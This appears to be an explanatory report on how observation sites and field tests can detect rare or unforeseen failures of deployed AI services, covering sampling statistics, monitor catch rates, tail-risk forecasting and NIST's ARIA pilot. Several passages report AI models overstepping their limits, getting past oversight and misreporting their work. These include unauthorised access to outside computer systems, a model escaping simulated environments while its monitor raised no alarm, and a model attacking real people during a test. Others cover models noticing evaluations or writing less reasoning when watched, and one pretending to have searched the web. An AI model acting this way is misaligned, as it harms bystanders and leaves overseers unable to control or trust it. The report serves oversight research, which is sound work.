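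Human review of AI drafts can fail without leaving any trace, because the records show the same approval whether a reviewer read the draft carefully or didn't look at it. Investigators could measure how long reviewers spend on each draft and how many they accept unchanged, but a high acceptance rate may just mean that the drafts are good. Planting a few errors would distinguish careful reviewers from inattentive ones, though a hospital would need a safeguard to stop a planted error from reaching a patient.

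Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI service tells users what they already believe at the expense of the truth. Users who enjoy this are unlikely to complain, and workshop participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

A direct way to test whether a service changes its answers to agree with users is to ask it the same factual question on behalf of people with opposite opinions. Reviewers can also search records of real conversations for cases where the service changed its answer after the user objected. Someone then has to check whether the original answer was correct, because users are sometimes right to object.

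A harmless product can become risky when people use it in unplanned ways, even if the product does not change. Participants pointed out that the stakes depend on whether the users are children, doctors or people in elder care. Operators often do not know who their users are, sometimes for good privacy reasons, and employees may use personal accounts for work without their employer knowing.

Even a complete record of conversations may not reveal a user's purpose. A question about the maximum dose of a medicine could come from a nurse, a parent or a novelist. Rao and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how its models are used, cannot definitively determine the intention behind a request. Grouping requests by subject can still show that many people are using a service for something its makers never tested, and interviews can then establish why.

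People who release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have even less information. Participants called these models harder to monitor and impossible to retract. A testbed could show how one organisation uses such a model, but it would reveal little about the other copies.

### Failures among several agents

When several agents share a task, the task can fail even though each agent does its part as designed. For example, if one agent prepares a refund and another approves it, they may each rely on the other to check the customer's identity, and neither agent's record will contain an error. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* describes a classification by Cemri and colleagues, who used records of agents working together to identify failures in how the agents specify, coordinate and verify their work.

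Checking only the final result will miss many of these failures. Naveed and colleagues warn that an agent can reach a good answer after repeated loops, needless use of tools or an unsafe action. Investigators need every agent's steps in the right order. This is difficult when the agents run on different machines, because communication delays prevent anyone from recording all their states at the same instant. If the agents belong to different companies, each company may hold only part of the record.

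When Pan and colleagues questioned practitioners between April and November 2025, the practitioners had limited experience of agents working unsupervised for long periods. Of the deployed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Developers had restricted the agents to make them reliable. The practitioners' reports are therefore weak evidence of what happens when many agents work together for hours.

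### Which problems received attention

Operations and compliance made up smaller shares of both the workshop statements and the literature that Rao and colleagues examined. Workshop participants spoke relatively more about human factors, while the papers covered security more. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. They list more difficulties in that category than in any other, including poor understanding of users' intentions and behaviour.

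The comparison is rough because the team counted statements for the workshops but, for the literature, counted papers with at least one relevant excerpt. A paper with a single sentence on security therefore counted as much as one devoted to it. An appendix gives the number of excerpts from each paper by category, which helps readers find the papers that treat a subject at length.

The problems raised at a workshop also depend on who attends. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI, and some chose more than one role. Operations may have received little attention because companies already have good tools for it, or because few people who run servers attended.

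None of these counts shows how often a problem occurs. Participants might mention a rare failure many times because it was memorable. The organisers invited people to the smaller workshops for their expertise. Pan and colleagues, who recruited largely through professional networks and events, warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. They also focused on agents that had reached at least trial use, which leaves out teams that gave up earlier.

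A more important bias for unforeseen behaviour is that practitioners can describe only the failures they noticed, so silent failures are probably underrepresented. Participants mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data is easy to get. Their concerns are useful for choosing what an observation site should record, but the site's staff should also examine cases that fit none of the categories practitioners reported.

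### Barriers to finding problems

Participants complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring, and one asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial tools. Naveed and colleagues' review, published more than a year later, suggests that few have. Of 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. No source covered a whole system, from the incoming data to the effects on the people using it.

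A public testbed could introduce known faults into a service, measure which ones each tool finds, and compare results from before and after release. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists as an open question how well tests before release predict a system's later performance and risks.

When different companies supply parts of a service, the logs are scattered among them, which makes it harder to trace a problem to its cause. The model's developer often does not know how people use the model unless the company running the application shares that information, which privacy law or a contract may prevent. Removing personal details makes sharing easier but can remove the details that would explain a failure.

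Like the members of Japan's task force, workshop participants thought companies had weak reasons to look for problems. They added that customers must be willing to pay for monitoring, which costs more when people have to review the results. Qualified staff are also hard to find. One participant described waiting months for permission to carry out field studies, even ones exempt from full ethical review, and the service may have changed by the time permission arrives.

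Companies that find a problem may keep it private, partly to protect trade secrets. Participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour if it was not a conventional security flaw. Public incident databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. Thompson notes in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* that most harmful AI incidents go unreported. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) recommends a mandatory federal repository and a way for engineers to report failures anonymously.

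The US government has so far relied on voluntary measures. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, recommends that organisations notify the government and share information publicly when AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that break their operator's controls. The guidance mainly concerns training and evaluation, though it may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. In November, NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which uses the US government's term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, still listed sharing incident information and clarifying responsibilities as future work. A testbed that finds a fault in one company's service may therefore have no settled way to warn other companies that use the same model.

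## How much observation it takes to find a rare or unknown problem

Participants in the NIST workshops described failures without showing how often they occur. Anyone planning an observation site needs to estimate that frequency, because staff must record more sessions to have a good chance of seeing a rarer failure. The calculations are simplest for an idealised site, where every session has the same risk of failure, no session affects another, and reviewers recognise every failure. Real sites don't fully meet any of these conditions, so they usually need more sessions.

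### Seeing a known behaviour at least once

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 100,000 sessions. If p stands for this rate, the chance that a single session goes well is 1 − p, or 99.999%. The chance that two sessions both go well is 99.999% of 99.999%, and the chance that n sessions all go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the bad advice at least once is whatever remains:

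1 − (1 − p)^n

If the bad advice occurs once per 100,000 sessions on average, the chance of seeing at least one case in 100,000 sessions is only 63%. Cases occur at random, so some batches of that size contain two or three and 37% contain none. The chance reaches 95% after about 300,000 sessions.

| The behaviour occurs in | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 sessions | In 100,000 sessions | In 1 million sessions | Sessions for a 95% chance |
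|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 sessions | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 10% | 63% | 3 million |

A trial in which 500 volunteers hold ten sessions each produces 5,000 sessions, which gives a 5% chance of seeing the bad medical advice. The chance is much higher with a service that a whole government uses. Japan wants 180,000 civil servants to use AI, and if each of them opened the government's GENAI system twice, that would make 360,000 sessions.

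A single sighting of a behaviour gives only a rough estimate of its rate. One case in 300,000 sessions is compatible with anything from about 1 in 54,000 sessions to 1 in 12 million. Comparing rates takes more cases. If reviewers found four cases in the month before an update and eight in an equally busy month after it, chance could easily explain the difference. Chance could not plausibly explain a rise from 100 to 200, but the company may have to decide whether to withdraw the update long before it has that many cases.

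### What a clean record proves

Most small trials will find no cases of a rare problem. How much reassurance this offers depends on the expected number of cases, which is the number of observations (n) multiplied by the probability of the problem in each one (p). When p is small, the chance of finding no cases depends almost entirely on this expected number. The chance is about 37% if one case is expected, 14% if two are expected and 5% if three are expected.

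If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a testbed would observe n sessions without a failure less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three. After 5,000 sessions without a failure, the limit is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. At that rate, a service with a million sessions a day could still fail 600 times a day.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) applies this reasoning to road deaths. Americans were driving about 100 million miles for each death. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. (The rule of three gives 300 million miles for exactly one death per 100 million, so RAND's figure fits a slightly higher rate.) A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to drive that far. If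 one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, RAND's full report, Kalra and Paddock found that demonstrating the reliability of driverless cars could sometimes take hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in about six weeks, but a fleet that large would already expose the public to the risk, as driverless taxis now do. Similarly, only an AI service in wide use has enough sessions to reveal very rare failures, which is a reason to keep observing it after release.

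### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The rule of three applies only to a failure that someone has already named. Statisticians can also estimate how much remains undiscovered when nobody can list the possibilities. In the early 1940s Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, wanted to know how many new species he would find in another two years. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking German ciphers.

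Suppose reviewers read 10,000 sessions and sort the failures into kinds. They find 12 kinds that appeared once, 6 that appeared twice, and some more common ones. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of sessions. Here that is 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

The reason is that, assuming each session shows at most one kind of failure, exactly 12 of the 10,000 sessions contain a kind that appears in no other session. For each of these 12, reviewers who had seen only the other 9,999 sessions would find the failure new. The next session should have about the same chance, 12 in 10,000, of showing a new kind of failure.

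In a service with a million sessions a day, a 0.12% chance means that about 1,200 sessions a day would show a kind of failure the reviewers had never recorded. The staff can recalculate the chance as a trial continues. If they reach 100,000 sessions and the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once is still 12, the chance will have fallen to 0.012%.

The statistician Anne Chao worked out a lower bound on the number of kinds still unseen. It is the square of the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by twice the number seen exactly twice. In the example, 12 kinds were seen once and 6 were seen twice, so the bound is 12 × 12 / (2 × 6) = 12.

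The reasoning starts by assuming that all kinds of failure are equally common. If each appears on average once in 10,000 sessions, about 37% of the kinds will not appear in that many sessions, 37% will appear once and 18% will appear twice. Twice as many kinds will then appear once as appear twice, as in the example, and the number unseen will equal the number seen once, which is 12. In reality some kinds are rarer than others and more likely to be missed, so 12 is a lower bound and the true number is probably higher. The bound is uncertain because the counts are so small, and a common correction lowers it to about nine.

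Both estimates depend on how the reviewers sort failures. Reviewers may disagree about whether an invented court citation and an invented medical reference are one kind of failure or two, whereas biologists can usually agree on whether two butterflies belong to the same species. Finer sorting tends to create more kinds seen once and raise both estimates, so the staff should settle their sorting rules before they start counting. The estimates also don't measure how harmful the unseen kinds are, and reviewers won't count failures they don't recognise, such as flattery that users enjoy.

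### When a monitor misses cases

Nobody can read a million sessions, so an observation site needs an automatic monitor to select the ones worth reading. Suppose 100 of those sessions contain a particular problem, and the monitor catches half of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers would then receive 50 true cases and about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 in 200 flagged sessions would contain the problem. Reading all the flagged sessions would take about 840 hours at five minutes each.

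A monitor that caught all 100 cases would still leave reviewers with about 100 false alarms for each true case. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help more, even if the monitor still missed half the cases, because about 1 in 21 flagged sessions would contain a true case. Missing half the cases also means that staff need 600,000 sessions instead of 300,000 for a 95% chance of detecting a 1-in-100,000 behaviour, and that the upper limit after a clean record doubles to 6/n.

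Anthropic ran a search on this scale after its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training environments. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

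The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. These incidents were also easier to search for than most failures, because internet access leaves recognisable traces, while bad medical advice, for example, can look much like good advice.

A site can measure its monitor's catch rate by planting known cases or by collecting real ones by hand. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used hand-collected examples to check a monitor that detects cheating by AI models. The institute still treated its counts as lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some cases.

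Two people reviewing the same sessions separately can also estimate how many cases they have both missed. Suppose Aiko finds 20 cases, Ben finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. Ben found half of Aiko's cases, so if he also found half of all the cases, there are about 60 in total. Together they found 40, so about 20 remain. The estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same subtle cases.

A monitor's catch rate for one model may not hold for the next. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitors depend on are declining. In one experiment, the institute told models to try to escape from simulated, closed-off computer environments while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to ifeng.com's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, a pre-release version of Anthropic's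 Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of its runs. In the most weakly protected environment, 45% of its attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Some behaviours are too rare to appear in any test a site can realistically run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate their risk. The method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. Researchers can often calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer from the probabilities the model assigns to words, even if they never see that answer.

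Researchers calculate the chance that each request in a test set will produce a specific dangerous answer, then examine how the highest chances grow as the set gets larger. In an invented example with 1,000 requests, the tenth most dangerous request has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the answer, and the most dangerous has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent therefore falls by one-third, from 6 at the top-1% level to 4 at the top-0.1% level. The method assumes that the exponent keeps falling by one-third with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. The most dangerous of 10,000 requests should then have an exponent of about 2.67, or a chance of about 1 in 460, and the most dangerous of 100,000 should have an exponent of about 1.78, or a chance of about 1 in 60.

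Jones and colleagues give each request a score of −log(−log q), where q is the chance that the request produces the behaviour. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the size of the real deployment. They justify the straight line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

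The researchers tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the risk from the most dangerous request in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

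Jones and colleagues also considered the combined risk from many requests. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, there is an 86% chance that at least one will. A service can therefore be risky even if no single request reliably produces a dangerous answer.

The experiments assumed that test requests and real requests come from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tried the method on toxic messages that real users had sent to chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

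One of their artificial experiments shows how this can happen. A model had to keep a password secret, and a few optimised messages, 0.32% of the total, were much better than the others at extracting it. A test set of 44 messages usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the ordinary messages' scores therefore did not account for the optimised ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its failures are easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error on the toxic messages by a factor of 3.2. But a public testbed that receives a finished service usually cannot retrain the model.

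Researchers can also estimate how likely a rare harmful answer is by making such answers more common and then correcting for the change. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. It can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one such answer. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it estimates the risk for a given request without showing which requests people will make.

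Stored conversations can supply those requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. They used AI graders to count misbehaviour in these answers and forecast how the model would behave after release. Once it was released, they checked the forecasts by running the same graders on real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

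When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

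Williams and colleagues point out that even a simulation of a million conversations is unlikely to contain a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The formula gives about a 10% chance that it appears.

### Why more sessions may not help

All these calculations treat sessions as independent, but a person tends to use a service in similar ways each time. Suppose a bug affects only the 1 user in 100,000 who has an unusual setting. A trial with 3,000 people has a 3% chance of including such a user, whether each person has one session or a hundred. Recruiting more people would be better than recording the same people for longer, unless the problem takes time to develop.

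When sessions are only partly alike, statisticians calculate an effective number of sessions:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of sessions per person. The correlation r is 0 if one person's sessions are no more alike than strangers' sessions, and 1 if all of one person's sessions turn out the same. With 300,000 sessions from 3,000 people and an r of 0.1, the effective number of sessions is about 27,500. If the problem never appears in those sessions, the upper limit on its rate is then roughly 1 in 9,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

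Model updates also reduce the number of sessions observed for each version. If a company changes the model twice during a trial of 300,000 sessions, each version might get 100,000, and a 1-in-100,000 behaviour present in only one version would have a 63% chance of appearing at least once. Staff can combine results from different versions only if they have reason to think the updates did not affect the behaviour they are counting.

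Behaviour can shift even when the model keeps the same name. In the ChatGPT data, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during a single deployment than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came between models. OpenAI had adjusted the model's standing instructions and other settings during the deployments, so the researchers could not separate the effects of these adjustments from the effects of users asking for different things.

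Volunteers pose a harder problem because they may differ from ordinary users in ways that affect how often a service misbehaves. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful dieting advice in 1 of every 1,000 sessions with teenagers and never to adults. If teenagers account for 10% of ordinary use, 30,000 ordinary sessions would probably reveal the problem. If they account for only 1% of a trial's sessions, the staff would need 300,000 sessions, and a trial that admitted only adults would never reveal it.

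Researchers call this selection bias. If a group is too small, they can give its sessions more weight or recruit more of its members, but they cannot weight a group that is absent. Differences in attitude are harder to correct for than differences in age, because a site rarely knows the attitudes of the people who refused to take part. The EU's rules on consent and data deletion make such gaps likely.

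Two experiments suggest how much forecasts worsen when the test messages differ from those in deployment. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing their chats. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, partly because the conversations were older, but WildChat was still useful for learning which misbehaviours were common. In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test messages only from the mildest type and the deployment messages from the other types. The squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

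Testbeds are also subject to selection bias. Companies are likely to volunteer products they expect to do well, and a hospital that agrees to host a trial may have better technical staff than one that declines. Results from these services and hospitals could make AI look safer than it is elsewhere. A government could reduce this bias by selecting some services itself, if it had the power to require them to take part.

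### Models that notice a test

Test awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that someone is testing it. A model with this belief may behave better, or simply differently, and running more sessions of the same test will not remove the difference. According to the December 2026 findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of its runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that make models easier to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

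The 96% figure does not mean that the model changed its behaviour in 96% of runs. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and, in 43% of the transcripts, linked awareness of a test to a specific choice that Mythos 5.2 made. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect on behaviour was, or of whether it made the model look safer or less safe.

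Unrealistic tests can exaggerate problems as well as hide them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges towards misbehaviour reduced measured sabotage to near zero.

Researchers can measure test awareness by searching a model's reasoning for statements that it is in a test, or by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses the second method, with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do so.

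Observing real use avoids most of the problem, judging by Williams and colleagues' measurements of GPT-5.2. The model's reasoning explicitly mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real ChatGPT conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests. When the researchers asked the model to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each type of traditional test as tests. It also mislabelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, many from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

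The remaining risk depends on how much a trial resembles ordinary use. The operators of a supervised trial might mention monitoring in the model's instructions, restrict its tools or give it invented customer records, and each of these could suggest to the model that it is being tested. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Operators should therefore tell human participants about the monitoring but not mention it in the text the model receives.

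A model may not treat a situation as real even when its actions have real consequences. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The incident began in a test, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake in ordinary use, but a model could also make it in a live trial.

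Staff can check whether a trial looks artificial to the model by comparing how often the model explicitly mentions an alignment test in the trial and in ordinary traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison for another model. At the rate in real ChatGPT conversations, 10,000 trial sessions would contain about two such mentions. At the rates in the alignment tests, they would contain between 120 and 2,680. A high count would show that the trial looks artificial to the model, but a low count would be less informative because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

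## Field tests with recruited users

In a field test, researchers can record recruited users' sessions and also question the users. They can then compare what a service did with what each person wanted from it and what they noticed.

NIST built its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme partly around such tests. Mark Przybocki, who heads NIST's Information Access Division, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can help reveal "positive and negative impacts that are not known ahead of time". NIST piloted the approach in late 2024. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues' pilot report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

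### ARIA's three levels of testing

The applications were chatbots built for one or more of the three scenarios in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024). Each scenario is a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot has to discuss a series without giving away the plot, as another service might have to protect private data. In Meal Planner, it has to respect the user's diet, allergies and budget, which tests whether a service works equally well for different people. In Pathfinder, it gives travel advice and must not confidently state falsehoods.

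Each scenario has a guardrail, a rule about what the chatbot may and may not tell the user. A chatbot violates it by releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. For example, a chatbot that refused to discuss television at all would fail the TV Spoilers scenario.

Model testing checks whether an application has the abilities its developer claims and follows its guardrail when someone asks directly. NIST (2025) published short scripts with the pilot report, with three prompts for television, five for travel and eight for meals. The meal script asks how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then changes the requirements to account for a vegetarian, a $50 budget, eight guests, a nut allergy and a person with coeliac disease.

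In red teaming, people try to make the application break its guardrail, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. They then report in a questionnaire how many attacks they tried, how many worked, and whether the application produced harmful results outside the original scenario. The last question is the pilot's most direct attempt to find problems nobody had listed, and the field testers' questionnaire has no equivalent.

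Field testing covers ordinary use. NIST planned to recruit federal government volunteers for the pilot and pay testers in later rounds. Its *ARIA Field Tester Orientation* asked testers to behave as they normally would. Before each scenario, they had a "free play" session on any topic. They then planned a meal or a trip to suit their own preferences, or asked about a TV series, and continued until they felt they had the information they needed. The common interface hid which application they were using.

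After each scenario, the field testers rated the information on seven-point scales, such as unhelpful to helpful and inaccurate to accurate. They said whether they had seen spoilers, unsuitable food or false travel information, and whether they trusted the application. They also estimated how likely they were to watch the series, cook the meal or take the trip, and explained why. The instructions mention no questionnaire after free play, although those sessions were closest to how people use a chatbot at home.

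### How annotators judged the dialogues

Users can miss a chatbot's mistakes, so NIST also had trained annotators read the dialogues. According to *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024), annotators receive reference material, such as the plot of a series, and must not guess at a user's motives. Nobody tells them which testing level a dialogue comes from, though they can often recognise a red teamer's attack.

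In the pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues. They found it difficult to judge whether the application had violated its guardrail. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. Under the design, annotators discuss their disagreements and try to reach a consensus, a step called calibration. The calibrated results contain 49 violations and 218 dialogues or judgements without one. Violations made up 29% of the definite answers before calibration and 18% after, but the calibrated set is much smaller and may contain a different mix of cases.

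The order of the annotation also limits what it can find. Under the design, annotators examine a dialogue's content, its style and the user's reaction only if they
 have found a guardrail violation. Other dialogues get only questions about how useful they were. If a meal planner respected every stated allergy but encouraged a tester to skip meals, annotators might find no violation, and the dialogue would not get the closer reading that could have identified the problem.

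### Working one rating through the index

The Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx, combines the annotators' judgements with the testers' ratings. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain the calculation in *Branching Out* and use it to score three applications, one for each scenario. They used ratings from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and annotations of 196 sessions. They convert every answer to a number from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk. The pilot index covers only validity and reliability, which roughly means whether an application does what it is supposed to do.

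Field testers rated how helpful the TV application was on a seven-point scale, where the best rating converts to a score of 0, the middle one to 5 and the worst to 10. The application scored 5.00, so the typical tester found it neither helpful nor unhelpful. It also scored 5.00 for incompleteness and for dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for revealing spoilers. Its score for user perception is the median of these five scores, 5.00.

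Annotators gave the TV application's field-testing dialogues an average score of 3.58. Its score for field testing as a whole is 4.29, halfway between 3.58 and 5.00. The overall score is the highest of the scores for the three levels. The application scored 2.29 in model testing and 3.55 in red teaming, so its overall score is also 4.29.

Taking the highest level prevents a good result in one kind of test from hiding a bad result in another. But using the median for field testers' ratings can hide a problem that affects a minority. If 19 people answered the question about spoilers, up to nine could report seeing one and the median could still be 0.

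The annotators were less favourable than the testers on this point, scoring guardrail violations in the TV application's field-testing dialogues at 3.26. A tester who has not seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, so the evaluation plan proposes measuring the gap between what testers encounter and what they perceive. But the two scores measure slightly different things, because annotators also count cases where the chatbot withheld harmless information.

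### Where the levels disagreed

The three applications show three different patterns.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel (Pathfinder) | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television (TV Spoilers) | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meals (Meal Planner) | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank the applications, because each had a different task and the pilot index doesn't account for uncertainty. Comparing the levels within one application is more informative, though the small samples weaken this comparison too.

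The meal planner did far worse with the script than with people. Annotators scored it 9.00 for failing to operate as claimed in model testing and 1.88 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the model may struggle with single automated prompts, or that the script may not resemble real meal planning.

Annotators answered five of the same questions at both levels, and their published scores averaged 6.30 for the scripted dialogues and 2.84 for those with field testers. Inattentive users therefore cannot explain most of the gap. The application gave better answers to the field testers, perhaps because they asked for more ordinary meals or could rephrase a request that had gone wrong. Because the script had only eight prompts, a single fault that affected several answers could also have raised the model-testing score a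 lot.

The travel application showed the reverse. In model testing it scored a perfect 0 for operating as claimed, addressing the request and giving current information, but in field testing it scored 0.72, 2.57 and 2.81 respectively. The model-testing script covered one trip, from Gaithersburg in Maryland to Baltimore, while field testers asked about travel of their own choosing. This kind of disagreement is more useful to an observation site, because a developer who relied on the script would have seen little reason to investigate.

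The TV application scored worse with ordinary users than with red teamers, who were trying to break it. The field testers' lukewarm ratings account for this, since annotators scored the red-teaming dialogues slightly worse than the field-test ones. The typical field tester saw no spoilers but did not find the answers especially helpful or complete. A chatbot that avoids spoilers by saying too little would produce this pattern, because a red teamer looking for spoilers would have less reason to care about incomplete answers.

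Some of the scores may reflect the annotators more than the applications. In field testing, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for giving low-value information, and in red teaming all three scored 4.69. Three chatbots with different tasks are unlikely to be so evenly matched. Only two annotators worked on the category that includes this question, and they made 65 annotations in all.

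Every score in the index is based on a question that NIST wrote in advance, so none of these disagreements counts as discovering an unforeseen behaviour. They do show which dialogues are worth an open-ended reading. A reader could start with the travel sessions in which the application gave outdated information and look for other problems.

### Comparing people with the model alone

ARIA's pilot had no comparison group doing the same tasks without AI, so it could not show whether the applications left anyone better off. Experiments that randomly assign people or tasks can show this.

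In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems from a set of ten. Participants had to identify a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked.

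Given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out details that the model needed, and they did not always adopt its correct suggestions. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures either.

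The models in that experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the gap may now be smaller. Even so, a test that supplies a complete description of the symptoms won't show what happens when a person forgets to mention one. Staff at an observation site for a medical chatbot would need the user's final decision as well as the conversation, because users can choose wrongly even after the chatbot has given them the right answer.

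*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a second experiment, which shows why researchers should not rely on users' impressions. Sixteen experienced programmers carried out 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

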